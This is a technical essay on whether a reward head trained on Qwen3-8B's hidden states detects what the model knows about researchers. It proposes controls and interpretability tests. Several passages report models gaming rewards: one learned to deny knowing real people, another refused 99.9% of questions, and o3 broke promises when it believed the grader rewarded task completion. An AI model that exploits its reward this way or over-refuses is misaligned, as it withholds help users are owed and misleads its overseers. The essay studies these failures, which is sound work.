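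Spontaneous denials about real researchers are hard to collect. If Qwen3-8B denies knowing a famous physicist once in 10,000 completions, collecting 64 such denials takes about 640,000 completions, and they may be odd in other ways. Leaving out real researchers would mean the labels no longer reverse, so a head that simply prefers hedges would pass. A practical substitute is to generate the plain answers with a note too, with the same instructions on brevity and tone as kalomaze's note but a statement that the name is familiar. After the experimenter deletes both notes, every completion is missing the note it was generated with, so a missing note no longer marks one side. Even with this design, a false denial about a famous person would still be surprising text.

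### One question template, then one text

The question-wording explanation is easy to test by asking about real and invented researchers with the same template, such as "What is [name] best known for?", and balancing fields and periods across the two groups. If the head had been identifying the groups by the level of detail in the question, its accuracy would fall to 50%. If it still succeeds, it must be using the name or the completions.

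The template alone can also cause a fall in accuracy, because reward models can be very sensitive to how a prompt is worded. In the test with pleasant situations, the five reward models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied were right in 42% to 59% of cases when the prompt asked whether a situation was pleasant, and in 69% to 79% when it asked for a description of a pleasant situation. On pairs of morally acceptable and unacceptable actions, a similar change raised one model's accuracy from 39% to 99.6%. So the experimenter should use several templates, some broad and some detailed, and apply each one to both groups.

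The style of a name can still reveal its group, because models reuse names such as "Elara" when they invent people. Recombining the names of real scientists, as in "Marie Feynman", avoids this, because each part stays as common as before while the full name belongs to nobody famous.

The name swap goes further because it keeps the completions identical too. The experimenter writes two texts of equal length that fit any name. One, $P$, is a plain answer such as "[Name] is a chemist known for work on crystals." The other, $H$, is a hedge such as "I'm not aware of a chemist called [Name]." The head then scores both texts under a famous name $A$ and an invented name $B$, with the name changed in the question as well:

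$$I = \big[r(P,A)-r(H,A)\big]-\big[r(P,B)-r(H,B)\big].$$

The hedge's scores under the two names can't be compared directly. Changing the name changes the prompt, and each prompt has its own constant, which cancels only inside the brackets.

In kalomaze's published means, the same quantity is $1.72 + 1.38 = 3.10$. If the swap gives about 3, the name alone is enough to produce the whole effect. A result near zero would mean that the head had used other differences between the two groups, such as the wording of the questions. Both names appear with the same texts, so length, tone, formatting and stock phrases can't produce an effect by themselves. They could do so only in combination with the name, for example if the head scores long answers higher when they are about familiar people. Giving the answers equal lengths and a common style limits this too.

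Even swapping one word can change other features of the text. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for gender bias by changing the pronoun in each sentence. Male and female versions had the same number of tokens, and the Skywork reward model preferred the male one in 73% of pairs. But in 34 of the 240 sentences, "they" also required "were" instead of "was". Skywork preferred the neutral version to the female one in 76% of those pairs, compared with 54% of the rest. Rare names often split into more tokens than famous ones, so an experimenter should match the token counts. It also helps to score identical inputs twice. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored theirs with a different batch size, between 2% and 20% of the pronoun preferences changed, depending on the reward model.

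The swap can't separate knowledge from familiarity. When "Marie Curie" replaces an invented name, Qwen3-8B can recall many facts, but it has also seen her name thousands of times. Both explanations therefore predict the same $I$. So does the surprise explanation, because a denial is far less likely about Curie than about an invented person. Replacing an invented name with that of the much-credited photographer would change familiarity without changing recall, so a large $I$ there would count against the knowledge explanation. But it is hard to find enough people like that.

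### People of middling fame

Researchers who are neither famous nor obscure offer a better way to separate the two explanations, because Qwen3-8B will be able to answer questions about some of them and not others. The experimenter asks the model several factual questions about each person and samples, say, 20 answers to each question. A person counts as known if at least 18 answers to every question are correct, and as unknown if at most two answers to every question are correct. The experimenter excludes everyone else, then marks the plain answer as chosen for known people and the hedge as chosen for unknown people. Each known person is matched with an unknown person in the same field who has similar page views, and the same question templates are used for both.

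In these matched pairs, familiarity no longer predicts the labels. A head that uses only familiarity or question wording would score the same kind of completion higher for both people in a match. It would be right about one and wrong about the other, so its accuracy would be 50%. If the head does much better than that, its score varies with what Qwen3-8B can recall, beyond any effect of fame. This is the only test here that separates recall from familiarity. Testing whether the signal is specific to Qwen3-8B would require a comparison with another model's hidden states.

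Matching people by page views only roughly matches how often their names appeared in Qwen3-8B's training text. For example, a physicist who is famous in China may get few views on the English Wikipedia. If the known people were more familiar in ways that page views miss, a head that detects familiarity would score above 50% despite the matching.

The labels for what the language model knows can also be wrong. Repeated sampling doesn't protect against lucky guesses, because a model that guesses "Harvard" for every American professor may do so all 20 times. Questions whose answers are hard to guess protect better. A model that answers a question correctly 75% of the time would still reach the threshold of 18 correct answers out of 20 about 9% of the time. Requiring success on several questions lowers that rate. If one label in ten is wrong, even a reward model that detects knowledge perfectly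 would score only 90%.

A score near 50% also has two possible explanations. The head may be using familiarity, or the recall signal may be much weaker in the middling cases than in the extreme cases the head was trained on. Training a new head on the middling cases would help distinguish these explanations, because even a weak signal should give it some accuracy.

The two tests are strongest when combined. The experimenter can put the names of a matched pair into the same two fixed texts and compute $I$, with the known person as $A$ and the unknown one as $B$. The texts are then identical apart from the names, which are about equally familiar. If $I$ is reliably above zero, recall is the most plausible reason. The effect might still come from surprise, since Qwen3-8B may be less likely to deny knowing someone it can describe, but that surprise would itself depend on what the model knows.

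### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An experimenter trains a head as kalomaze did, then adds the controls one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place. At each stage, the experimenter also trains a new head and a text-only classifier on the new kind of pair. Every row after the first uses new people.

| Test set | Original head | New head | Text-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
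| Training pairs | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| New researchers, same recipe | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| One set of question templates | 90% | 98% | 71% |
| Equal lengths and one style | 78% | 95% | 58% |
| Middling fame | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Middling fame, matched on page views | 57% | 70% | 51% |

The small drop from 100% to 99% rules out memorisation as the main explanation. But the text-only classifier gets 97% on the same pairs, so the result so far provides almost no evidence about whether the reward model detects what the language model knows.

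With shared templates, the original head's accuracy fell by nine points, which suggests that it had relied partly on the wording of the questions. The new head reaches 98% without that cue, so the hidden states must contain another one that works nearly as well. The text-only classifier still scores 71%, above the 50% expected if the text no longer revealed the group. Something in the names or completions must still reveal it, perhaps the leaked knowledge in false denials. The experimenter should find out what it is, since the heads could be using it too.

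When the answers have equal lengths and one style, the original head loses another 12 points, so it had been using style, probably in combination with a cue about the person. The new head stays at 95%, so a linear function can recognise the claim of ignorance without help from length or tone. But everyone in the data is still either famous or invented, so the new head could score just as well by detecting whether the person is familiar as by detecting what the language model knows.

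Both heads' accuracy drops sharply when the data is changed to moderately famous people, partly because some labels are wrong and some cases are borderline. Matching on page views then lowers each head's accuracy by another nine points, which is the best evidence in the table that both heads had used familiarity.

The final accuracy of 57% is low but probably not due to chance. With 400 people in the test and one independent pair for each, the 95% interval is about 52% to 62%. If one label in ten is wrong, the accuracy against the true labels would be about 59% for the original head and 75% for the new one. Qwen3-8B's hidden states would then contain a fair amount of information about what the model can recall, as kalomaze supposed, but the head trained on famous and invented people would use little of it.

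The sizes of the drops don't measure how much each cue contributed to the original 100% accuracy, because the cues overlap and a head that loses one can often use another. If the experimenter had equalised length and style first, accuracy might have barely changed, and the later change of templates might have lowered it by 20 points.

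## Which tests on the model itself would settle it?

Tests that change only the data share a weakness, because any two researchers differ in fame, field, nationality and the spelling of their names as well as in what Qwen3-8B knows about them. Those other differences are the same for every model, but models differ in what they know about each researcher. An experimenter can therefore keep the text fixed and change the model, either by switching to another one or by altering Qwen3-8B. If the head's preference follows the change in knowledge, the wording can't be the reason.

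### Subtracting what the question reveals

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information in a hidden state into two parts. Question-side information is what any competent reader could tell from the question, such as its subject or whether it offers a choice of answers. Model-side information is specific to the model, such as whether it has learned the fact being asked about.

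Seo and colleagues apply this to error prediction. Llama 3 8B receives a factual question, and a small network uses Llama's hidden state at the start of the answer to predict whether the answer will be correct. They then train a second network of the same design on the output of sBERT, a model with only 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a list of numbers summarising its meaning. sBERT can recognise the subject of a question, but it is too small to store many facts, and its gaps in knowledge should be unrelated to Llama's. If the second network can predict Llama's errors, it must be relying on the question rather than on what Llama knows.

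The second network's performance is the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). Subtracting it gives an estimate of the model-side part:

$$\text{model-side part} \approx A(\phi(s)) - A(\phi'(s')).$$

Here $s$ is Llama's hidden state, $s'$ is sBERT's output, $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the two networks, and $A$ is a measure of performance such as AUROC. Across six datasets, the AQE was between 0.67 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. A model that has almost no information about Llama can therefore achieve much of the error-prediction performance that appears to come from self-knowledge.

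Seo and colleagues found several shortcuts behind these figures:

- Subject: in the dataset ParaRel, Llama got nearly everything right in some subject areas and nearly everything wrong in others, so recognising the area often gives away the result.
- Question type: in the dataset Mintaka, Llama answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of numerical ones.
- Incomplete answer labels: ParaRel accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A model that answers "mathematics" counts as wrong, and the network can learn that questions about someone's field tend to produce "errors".

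They then removed some of the shortcuts, by testing on subject areas that were absent from training or by leaving out questions that compare two options:

| Dataset | Hidden state | Question only (AQE) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subject areas | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| HotpotQA | 0.806 | 0.701 | 0.104 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.732 | 0.554 | 0.178 |
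| Explain | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subject areas | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

(For HotpotQA, Seo and colleagues report a difference of 0.122, apparently because they subtracted the AQE of another dataset.)

Total performance fell in all three datasets. The difference grew in the two with short answers, so more of the remaining performance there seems to come from the model. It shrank in Explain, which asks for open-ended descriptions. These are probably the answers most like kalomaze's plain completions.

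Seo and colleagues also criticise an earlier dataset for marking questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable, whatever the model knows about mountains. kalomaze's labels have the same problem, since they would be identical for almost any model.

The subtraction works only if the two parts add up, and often they don't. In the made-up example with length and knowledge, knowledge would get only 0.4 percentage points from subtraction, although knowledge alone performs 26 points above chance. Seo and colleagues describe AQE as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, the full Shapley value averages the gains from adding knowledge first and adding it second, which gives 13.2 points here. But calculating it requires the performance of knowledge alone, which nobody can measure directly.

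Seo and colleagues' own results also suggest that subtraction underestimates model-side information. On ParaRel, a predictor that used only the probabilities of Llama's first answer token had an AUROC of 0.710, and they argue that these probabilities carry little question-side information. If they are right, model-side information alone raises AUROC about 0.21 above chance, more than three times the 0.062 from subtraction. Subtraction can also overestimate model-side information, because it includes any clue in the question that Llama detects and sBERT misses.

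They also differ from kalomaze in predicting an error before the model answers, because judging a finished answer is partly a reading-comprehension task. kalomaze's head scores finished completions, so its baseline needs the question and the completion together. An experimenter could run both through sBERT and train a Bradley-Terry head on the embeddings. Unlike a word count, this baseline could recognise a denial phrased in unfamiliar words.

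Alternatively, the experimenter could train a classifier to predict whether Qwen3-8B can answer a question from its hidden state at the end of the question. No completion exists at that point, so the classifier can't use length, tone or traces of the note. Accurate predictions would show that Qwen3-8B's hidden state contains information about what it can recall, but not that kalomaze's head uses that information.

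### The same people, two models

sBERT is useful in this method because it knows so little. A second model that knows about as much as Qwen3-8B, but about different people, would allow a stronger test.

The experimenter could ask Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B factual questions about several thousand moderately famous researchers and sort them into those that both models know, those that neither knows and those that only one knows. The next step is to train the same kind of head on each model's hidden states, using only the people that both or neither know. Both heads then score identical questions and completions about the people that only one model knows:

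| Only this model knows the person | Head on Qwen3-8B should prefer | Head on Llama should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Plain answer | Hedge |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hedge | Plain answer |

If both heads rely on the wording, the length or the person's general fame, they should rank each pair the same way. One is then right and the other wrong, so their average accuracy is 50%. At an average of 70%, the pairs that both heads get right would outnumber the pairs that both get wrong by 40 in every 100. Clues in the text can't easily produce that result, because the correct answer is different for each head.

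A third model should write the completions. If Qwen3-8B wrote them, they would be on-policy for one head and off-policy for the other, and that alone might make the two models react differently.

Familiarity remains a problem, because a model that knows nothing about a chemist may never have seen the name. Comparing Qwen3-8B with a smaller Qwen3 model would help. The two presumably trained on much the same text, so both saw each name about equally often, but the larger model should recall more. However, the smaller model would know few people whom the larger one doesn't, so half of the table would be nearly empty. If the larger model's head favoured plain answers in general, that preference could then be mistaken for knowledge. The smaller model may also recognise rare names less well, even if it has seen them just as often.

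### Teaching Qwen3-8B about an invented person

Fine-tuning lets the experimenter decide what the model knows. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, that take some claim for granted, and the experimenter trains the target model on them. For this test, the claims would be about the life and work of an invented researcher. Before training, kalomaze's head should score a hedged answer about her above a plain one. If the head detects knowledge, it should score the plain answer higher after training, and this reversal should occur only for her. The question and both answers stay the same throughout.

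For this to work, the new facts have to resemble ordinary knowledge inside the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this mainly by teaching false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. The model applied most of the false facts in related tasks and defended them when a second model argued against them. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, were more fragile.

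Slocum and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the last token's hidden state to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. They then applied it to questions followed by either the implanted answer or the real one. For all but the most implausible facts, the probe mostly classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. The probe has the same form as a linear reward head, so this result is close to the reversal the test requires.

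But a persuasive system prompt had a similar effect on the probe, although prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Because a reversal can come from text in the context as well as from what the model has learned, the test has to leave the invented researcher's biography out of the prompt.

In a stricter experiment, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false. Each probe trained on 59 of the 60 subjects and was tested on the remaining one. The probes identified most implanted falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. An invented person's biography resembles these cases because nothing the model has learned contradicts it. The researchers caution that a successful probe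 might be detecting a trace of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief. Those documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

Fine-tuning can also change how a model treats names it was never taught. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false fact per copy. They then measured how likely each copy was to continue "Is [name] real or fictional? It is" with "real" for the names of real things, famous fictional things and newly invented things such as the "Ondari River". The fine-tuned copies lost much of the original model's ability to separate real things from fictional ones. If kalomaze's head began to give the higher score to a plain answer about the invented researcher, the reason could be that the model now treats everyone as real.

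Another of their results is more encouraging. They decoded Qwen3-8B's middle layers into words and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In a fine-tuned copy, these words became rare for the false fact it had learned but not for other false facts. So the training can change Qwen3-8B's internal states fairly specifically, though it also has side effects.

Sutradhar and Roger's main method avoids most of the damage. They train one model on documents about thousands of facts, and put the fact each document is about in a marked part of the prompt before it. The model learns to act on whatever fact appears there. After training on 10,000 facts, it treated new facts as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original Qwen3-8B. The same model could be used for any number of invented researchers. But each biography would have to be in the prompt, so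 the head could compare the completion with that text, and the test would no longer measure recall.

Ordinary document fine-tuning is therefore the better choice, with two control names. One invented person appears in as many documents as the researcher, but only in photo credits and guest lists, which makes the name familiar without adding facts about the person. Another never appears at all. The explanations then predict different preferences:

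| Explanation | Taught with a biography | Only mentioned | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge awareness | Plain answer | Hedge | Hedge |
| Familiarity | Plain answer | Plain answer | Hedge |
| Question wording | Hedge | Hedge | Hedge |
| Model now takes everyone to be real | Plain answer | Plain answer | Plain answer |

The surprise explanation makes the same predictions as knowledge awareness if the biography makes a denial less likely.

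A design used to study a different problem would make the comparison cleaner. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on what they believe an automatic grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on matching documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 broke a promise in 87% of cases when the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they claimed that it rewards honesty.

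For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, both well below the rate before fine-tuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made honesty more prominent in general. Comparing a single copy with the original model would not have separated this side effect from the effect they wanted to measure.

For kalomaze's head, one copy of Qwen3-8B would learn the biography of invented person $A$ and see only mentions of $B$, and the other copy would get the reverse. If $M_c(p)$ is the plain answer's score minus the hedge's for person $p$ in copy $c$, the effect of knowing the facts is

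$$K=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[M_1(A)-M_1(B)\big]-\big[M_2(A)-M_2(B)\big]\Big).$$

A general shift towards plain answers in one copy cancels out in $K$, and so does anything about a name that is the same in both copies. If the head uses only familiarity, $K$ should be near zero. The experimenter should use the original head first. Fine-tuning could move the hidden states enough to make that head's weights unreliable, so the experimenter should then train a new head on each copy, leaving $A$ and $B$ out of the data.

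The main experiments in these three papers measure behaviour, truth-probe outputs or decoded words, and none uses a reward head. The cake result suggests that a linear function can detect implanted knowledge, but Slocum and colleagues trained their probe to separate true statements from false ones. kalomaze trained the reward head on hedges and plain answers, so the head may have learned something other than truth.

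### What contributes to a score and what changes it

Researchers can also intervene in the model's computation. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents an open-source library for doing this with reward models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Both add a vector to a running total, and the hidden state is that total. The score of a linear head therefore splits into one term per component:

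$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\big(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\big) + b.$$

Here $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's starting vector before the first layer. For kalomaze's head, the sum would stop at the layer the head reads. (In a head after the last layer, a rescaling step complicates the formula slightly.)

Attribution measures only what each component adds directly to the score. Patching runs the model on one completion, replaces a component's output with its output from the other completion, and lets the later layers recompute, so it also measures what those layers do with the component's output.

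Nadaf compared each component's contribution to the reward with its patching effect in two reward models with 8 billion parameters, Skywork's and ArmoRM. For a Skywork pair that differed in helpfulness, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions, at 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units of reward. But the first two MLPs and the first attention component had the largest patching effects, at 30.3, 11.5 and 6.1. Over all 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so a large contribution did not indicate a large patching effect.

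Nadaf attributes the difference to redundancy, since other components can compensate for a missing late MLP but not for a missing early one. The evidence is thin, because each average comes from only three pairs of completions. The early effects may also be large simply because the two completions have different words at the same positions, so swapping the first layers' outputs is rather like scrambling the text. Still, finding that one component contributed most to kalomaze's score wouldn't show that the score depends on it.

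### Erasing length and style

Another test is to remove a direction for length or style from the hidden state and measure pair accuracy again. At the layer the head reads, this amounts to editing the head's weights, as the work on bias directions showed, and label reversal has already removed nearly all simple preference for length from those weights. But the head could still favor long answers about familiar people and short answers about unfamiliar people. The experimenter should therefore remove length at an earlier layer, ideally before the model combines it with the name, and let the later layers run as usual.

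The experimenter should find the length direction in unrelated text, such as long and short recipes, because the short completions in kalomaze's data are also the ones that claim ignorance. Removing a direction found in that data would remove both signals. After removing the direction, the experimenter should check that a new classifier can no longer recover length from the hidden states, and compare the result with that of removing a random direction. If the head's accuracy stays the same, the head doesn't need length. If its accuracy falls, the direction may have carried other information too.

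Nadaf's results show that the names of such directions can be unreliable. Nadaf derived six directions from contrasting examples and added them to Skywork's hidden states. Adding one unit raised the reward by 0.91 for "verbosity", 0.77 for "confidence" and 0.71 for "hedging". Confidence and hedging should be roughly opposites, so their directions probably share something that neither name describes. In separate tests with two or three pairs each, however, Skywork gave lower scores to longer texts and to more confident ones.

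The increases also add little causal evidence. For all six directions, the increase was about 2.9 times the cosine between the direction and the head's weights. We would expect this if Nadaf added the directions just before the head, where adding $\alpha v$ changes the score by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$ regardless of what the model computes before it.

ArmoRM shows that features can overlap even when developers give them separate names. It has 19 linear heads with labels such as "helpfulness", "correctness" and "safety". In a 2026 audit, a researcher scored 1,600 responses with each head. The scores for helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, and those for safety and honesty 0.86. Simple classifiers on the final hidden state could also tell whether a head's score was above or below its median with 74% to 92% accuracy, which is unsurprising because each score is a linear function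 of that state.

The researcher then selected 200 pairs in which human raters had found one response clearly more helpful and the two otherwise similar. The helpfulness head chose the more helpful response in 67% of pairs and the safety head in 71%. The difference is only eight pairs, so the safety head wasn't clearly better, but the helpfulness head showed no advantage in judging helpfulness.

The heads' weights were nearly perpendicular to one another, so the overlap comes mostly from the hidden states. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, two scores have the covariance

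$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_1\cdot h,\;w_2\cdot h)=w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2.$$

Two linear scores with perpendicular weights can still be strongly correlated when the hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. So kalomaze's weights could be perpendicular to a familiarity direction while the score still rises and falls with familiarity. A classifier that decodes "knows this person" from Qwen3-8B wouldn't prove that the model has a separate feature for it.

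The choice of data can also hide a signal that a head has. ArmoRM's verbosity head agreed with human preferences in 39% of ordinary pairs but chose the more verbose response in 95% of pairs that differed mainly in verbosity. Similarly, a head that fails to separate knowledge from familiarity when tested on famous and invented people might succeed on better-chosen cases.

### Patching and steering at the name

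Patching the hidden states at the name doesn't require a direction with a label. The experimenter uses one question template and two fixed completions that don't repeat the name. The model processes them with an invented name $B$, but at a chosen layer the experimenter replaces the hidden states at the name's tokens with those from a run with a famous name $A$. If $M$ is the plain answer's score minus the hedge's, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

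$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_B}{M_A-M_B}.$$

The two names need the same number of tokens. Patching before the first layer is the same as swapping the names, so the share starts at 1. It falls in later layers because other tokens have already picked up information from the original name. If the share stays high into the middle layers, the score depends on what the model has computed about the person by then. If it drops almost immediately, the head may rely on something simpler, such as the spelling of the name.

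Patching a famous name over an invented one transfers both recall and familiarity. A better test uses the fine-tuned copies, patching the name that the model has seen with a biography over the name it has seen only in lists. If this moves the head's preference from the hedge to the plain answer, a difference in familiarity is unlikely to be the reason.

Steering would test whether the head's score responds to the features for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues used to change whether models answered. For kalomaze's head, the text would stay fixed and only the score could change. The experimenter would first have to find similar features in Qwen3-8B, then raise the "known" feature at an invented name and see whether the head begins to prefer the plain answer. The steering has to happen well before the layer the head reads, because changing the head's own input changes the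 score by simple arithmetic.

The test should include random features of the same size as a comparison, and the changes should be modest because large ones may push the model into states that never occur naturally. Nadaf's library includes a check that flags patched states far from the normal range, and a similar check would be useful for steering.

If steering with the "known" feature changes the preference and steering with random features doesn't, the head depends on a signal that also helps determine whether the model answers. That signal could still be familiarity. The fine-tuned copies can also help test this, because they include a name that the model has seen thousands of times while learning little about the person. If the "known" feature is as active on that name as on the one with a biography, steering with it can't show whether the head detects knowledge or familiarity.

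## Does training a model against the score show that it tracks knowledge?

In the second half of the experiment, kalomaze used the head's score to train Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the head scores them, and each training step makes well-scored answers more likely. kalomaze reports that the model learned to doubt invented people and kept answering questions about real ones. This doesn't confirm that the score tracks knowledge. Although training on a bad measure often produces bad behaviour, many other scores could have taught the model the same thing.

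The successful run took about 300 steps. At intervals, kalomaze tested the model on unseen questions of the same two types and tracked four rates:

- Refusals: the model treats an invented person as made up.
- Partial hedges: it expresses doubt about an invented person but still discusses the researcher as a hypothetical.
- Uncritical answers: it accepts the invented person entirely.
- Substantive answers: it answers a question about a real researcher correctly and in some detail.

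kalomaze published the curves as images, and the text of the post gives no rates, no number of test questions and no number of repeat runs. The text supports only a claim about direction: confabulation became less common, and the model didn't start denying what it knew.

### Why the first attempts failed

In kalomaze's first attempts, the model increasingly denied knowing real people as training went on. These attempts used unequal numbers of questions about real and invented people, and the uncapped raw score as the reward. The denials increased even though label reversal was supposed to prevent them and the head had ranked every false denial in kalomaze's pairs below the substantive answer.

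The imbalance alone could explain the failure. kalomaze doesn't say which group was larger, but suppose it was the invented people. The published mean scores then give these average rewards for three simple strategies:

| Strategy | 50% invented people | 80% invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every question plainly | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Deny knowing anyone | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Answer about real people, deny knowing invented ones | 1.98 | 1.92 |

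Scores on different prompts include arbitrary constants, but these add the same amount to every strategy. The last strategy always scores highest, but the model has to learn when to use it. Denying more often on every kind of question is a simpler change, and it raises the total score once more than about 56% of the questions concern invented people. The model could therefore learn to deny more often even if the head ranked every pair correctly.

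Similar failures occur without any reward head. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search tool, and another language model checked the answers. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model refused 52% of the test questions. When the model was first trained on worked examples, the same share of unanswerable questions led to only 1.8% refusals. In a separate experiment, a correct answer earned 1 point and a refusal 0.05, and the model ended up refusing 99.9% of the time.

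The failure could also occur if the head gives some credit to hedging in general. If a phrase such as "I could be wrong about this" raises the score no matter who the person is, the model can score higher by adding it to every answer, and may go on to deny knowing people altogether. The published means don't show this preference, since plain answers score slightly higher on average across both groups. But those means describe hedges that followed kalomaze's note. During reinforcement learning, the model can write other kinds of hedge, which the head may score differently.

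A head that does track knowledge could fail too. A linear score has no maximum, and training can push it far beyond the values in the head's own training data. If agreement between a completion and the model's knowledge can add at most 2 points, any increase beyond that has to come from other properties, such as a cautious tone, and further training will mostly change those. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation can turn small imperfections in a reward into systematic exploitation.

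To help tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could use the original head to score the false denials that the model learned to write in the failed runs, alongside plain answers to the same questions. If the denials score lower, the head still ranks them correctly and the imbalance is the likely cause. If they score higher, the head is rewarding the wrong answer. Scores near 2 would then suggest a general credit for hedging, while scores of 5 or 10 would suggest that training had pushed the head out of its range. kalomaze doesn't report these scores.

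### Why the repair would help many heads

kalomaze made two changes. The new training set was balanced between real and invented people, and the target was no longer the highest possible score but the distribution of scores that chosen completions had received. The post gives no formula. A simplified version would be

$$R = -(r-\mu)^2,$$

where $r$ is the head's score and $\mu$ is the average score of chosen completions, about 2. A false denial with a score of 0.36 then gets a reward of −2.7, and a completion with a score of 5 gets −9, so the model has no reason to push the score ever higher. kalomaze's version also aims for the spread of the chosen scores. According to kalomaze, the model's outputs converged towards the preferred distribution, and their entropy rose slightly when it might have collapsed.

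kalomaze doesn't report a run with only one of the changes, so we can't tell which of them was necessary. In the table, balancing the questions is enough to make blanket denial less rewarding than blanket answering. Limiting the reward also helps with ordinary reward models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) tested a lower ceiling on the reward and a stronger KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from its starting version. Raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the model's win rate, and a lower ceiling had a similar effect.

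Neither change depends on what the head detects. Training against a head that scores long answers highly after broad questions and short denials highly after detailed ones would improve all four of kalomaze's measures, provided the test questions come from the same recipes as the training questions. Even a short script could serve as the reward if it had a list of the invented names and searched each completion for denial phrases. This script would be a useful control, because if training against it produced the same four curves, the curves would not be evidence that the head detects knowledge.

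A reward based on a list of names, with no information about what the model knows, could still train the model to use its own knowledge or familiarity. If Qwen3-8B has features for known and unknown entities like those in Gemma 2, the script would reward the model for denying knowledge when the "unknown" feature is active. Training could then strengthen the link between that feature and denial.

Good performance is also imperfect evidence about what the trained model represents. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small artificial machines whose hidden state was known, then checked whether a probe could recover that state from each agent's network. In one class of machines, the probe failed in 86 of 103 cases. Most of those agents had also earned little reward. High reward without a recoverable hidden state was rare but did occur.

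### The transfer example

kalomaze gives one example of the new behaviour on a topic outside the training questions. The user asserts something false. The original model confidently agrees, while the trained model correctly objects, though it garbles an unrelated detail. kalomaze writes that the behaviour transfers "as you would expect".

A single example can't establish that. If the original model already objected in 40% of its samples and training changed nothing, there would still be a 24% chance that one sample from before training didn't object and one from after did. kalomaze also doesn't say how many prompts were tried.

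If the change is real, the model may have learned to check claims against what it knows, or it may just have become more argumentative. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) includes a test for the second possibility, which measures whether a model contradicts true statements after too much training against hallucination. A model that disputes every confident assertion would do well on kalomaze's example but badly on that test.

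The original model may also have recognised the error and gone along with it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) studies false claims inside routine requests, such as comparing two AI models that don't exist, and attributes many missed corrections to the form of the request. Training could have made Qwen3-8B more likely to object without making it better at detecting errors. A fairer test would use several hundred assertions, half of them true, and check whether objections increased only for the false ones.

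### Other rewards based on hidden states

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extensive experiment by the company Goodfire on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims in long answers and checked them by web search. The researchers used the results to train probes that find claims in Gemma's answers and estimate whether each one is made up. When the probes flagged a claim as probably made up, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, which also had to be readable and on topic to earn a high reward.

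The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% when it used the best of 32 attempts at each intervention. Inserting the interventions into the answer accounted for 35 percentage points of that reduction, because it made the rest of the answer more accurate. The retractions and corrections themselves accounted for another 13 points. The remaining 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less without interventions, which is the part most comparable to kalomaze's result. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

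These labels are much closer to knowledge than kalomaze's because they depend on whether particular claims are true, and one answer can contain both true and false claims. The evaluation also checked facts, but it used much the same Gemini procedure as the labelling, so errors in that procedure could affect both. Prasad and colleagues audited the results by hand to reduce this risk.

They also ran the reward probes on the hidden states of the original Gemma, which training didn't change. The model being trained could then raise its reward only by writing different text, not by altering the hidden states the probes read. kalomaze doesn't say whether the head still read the frozen Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning.

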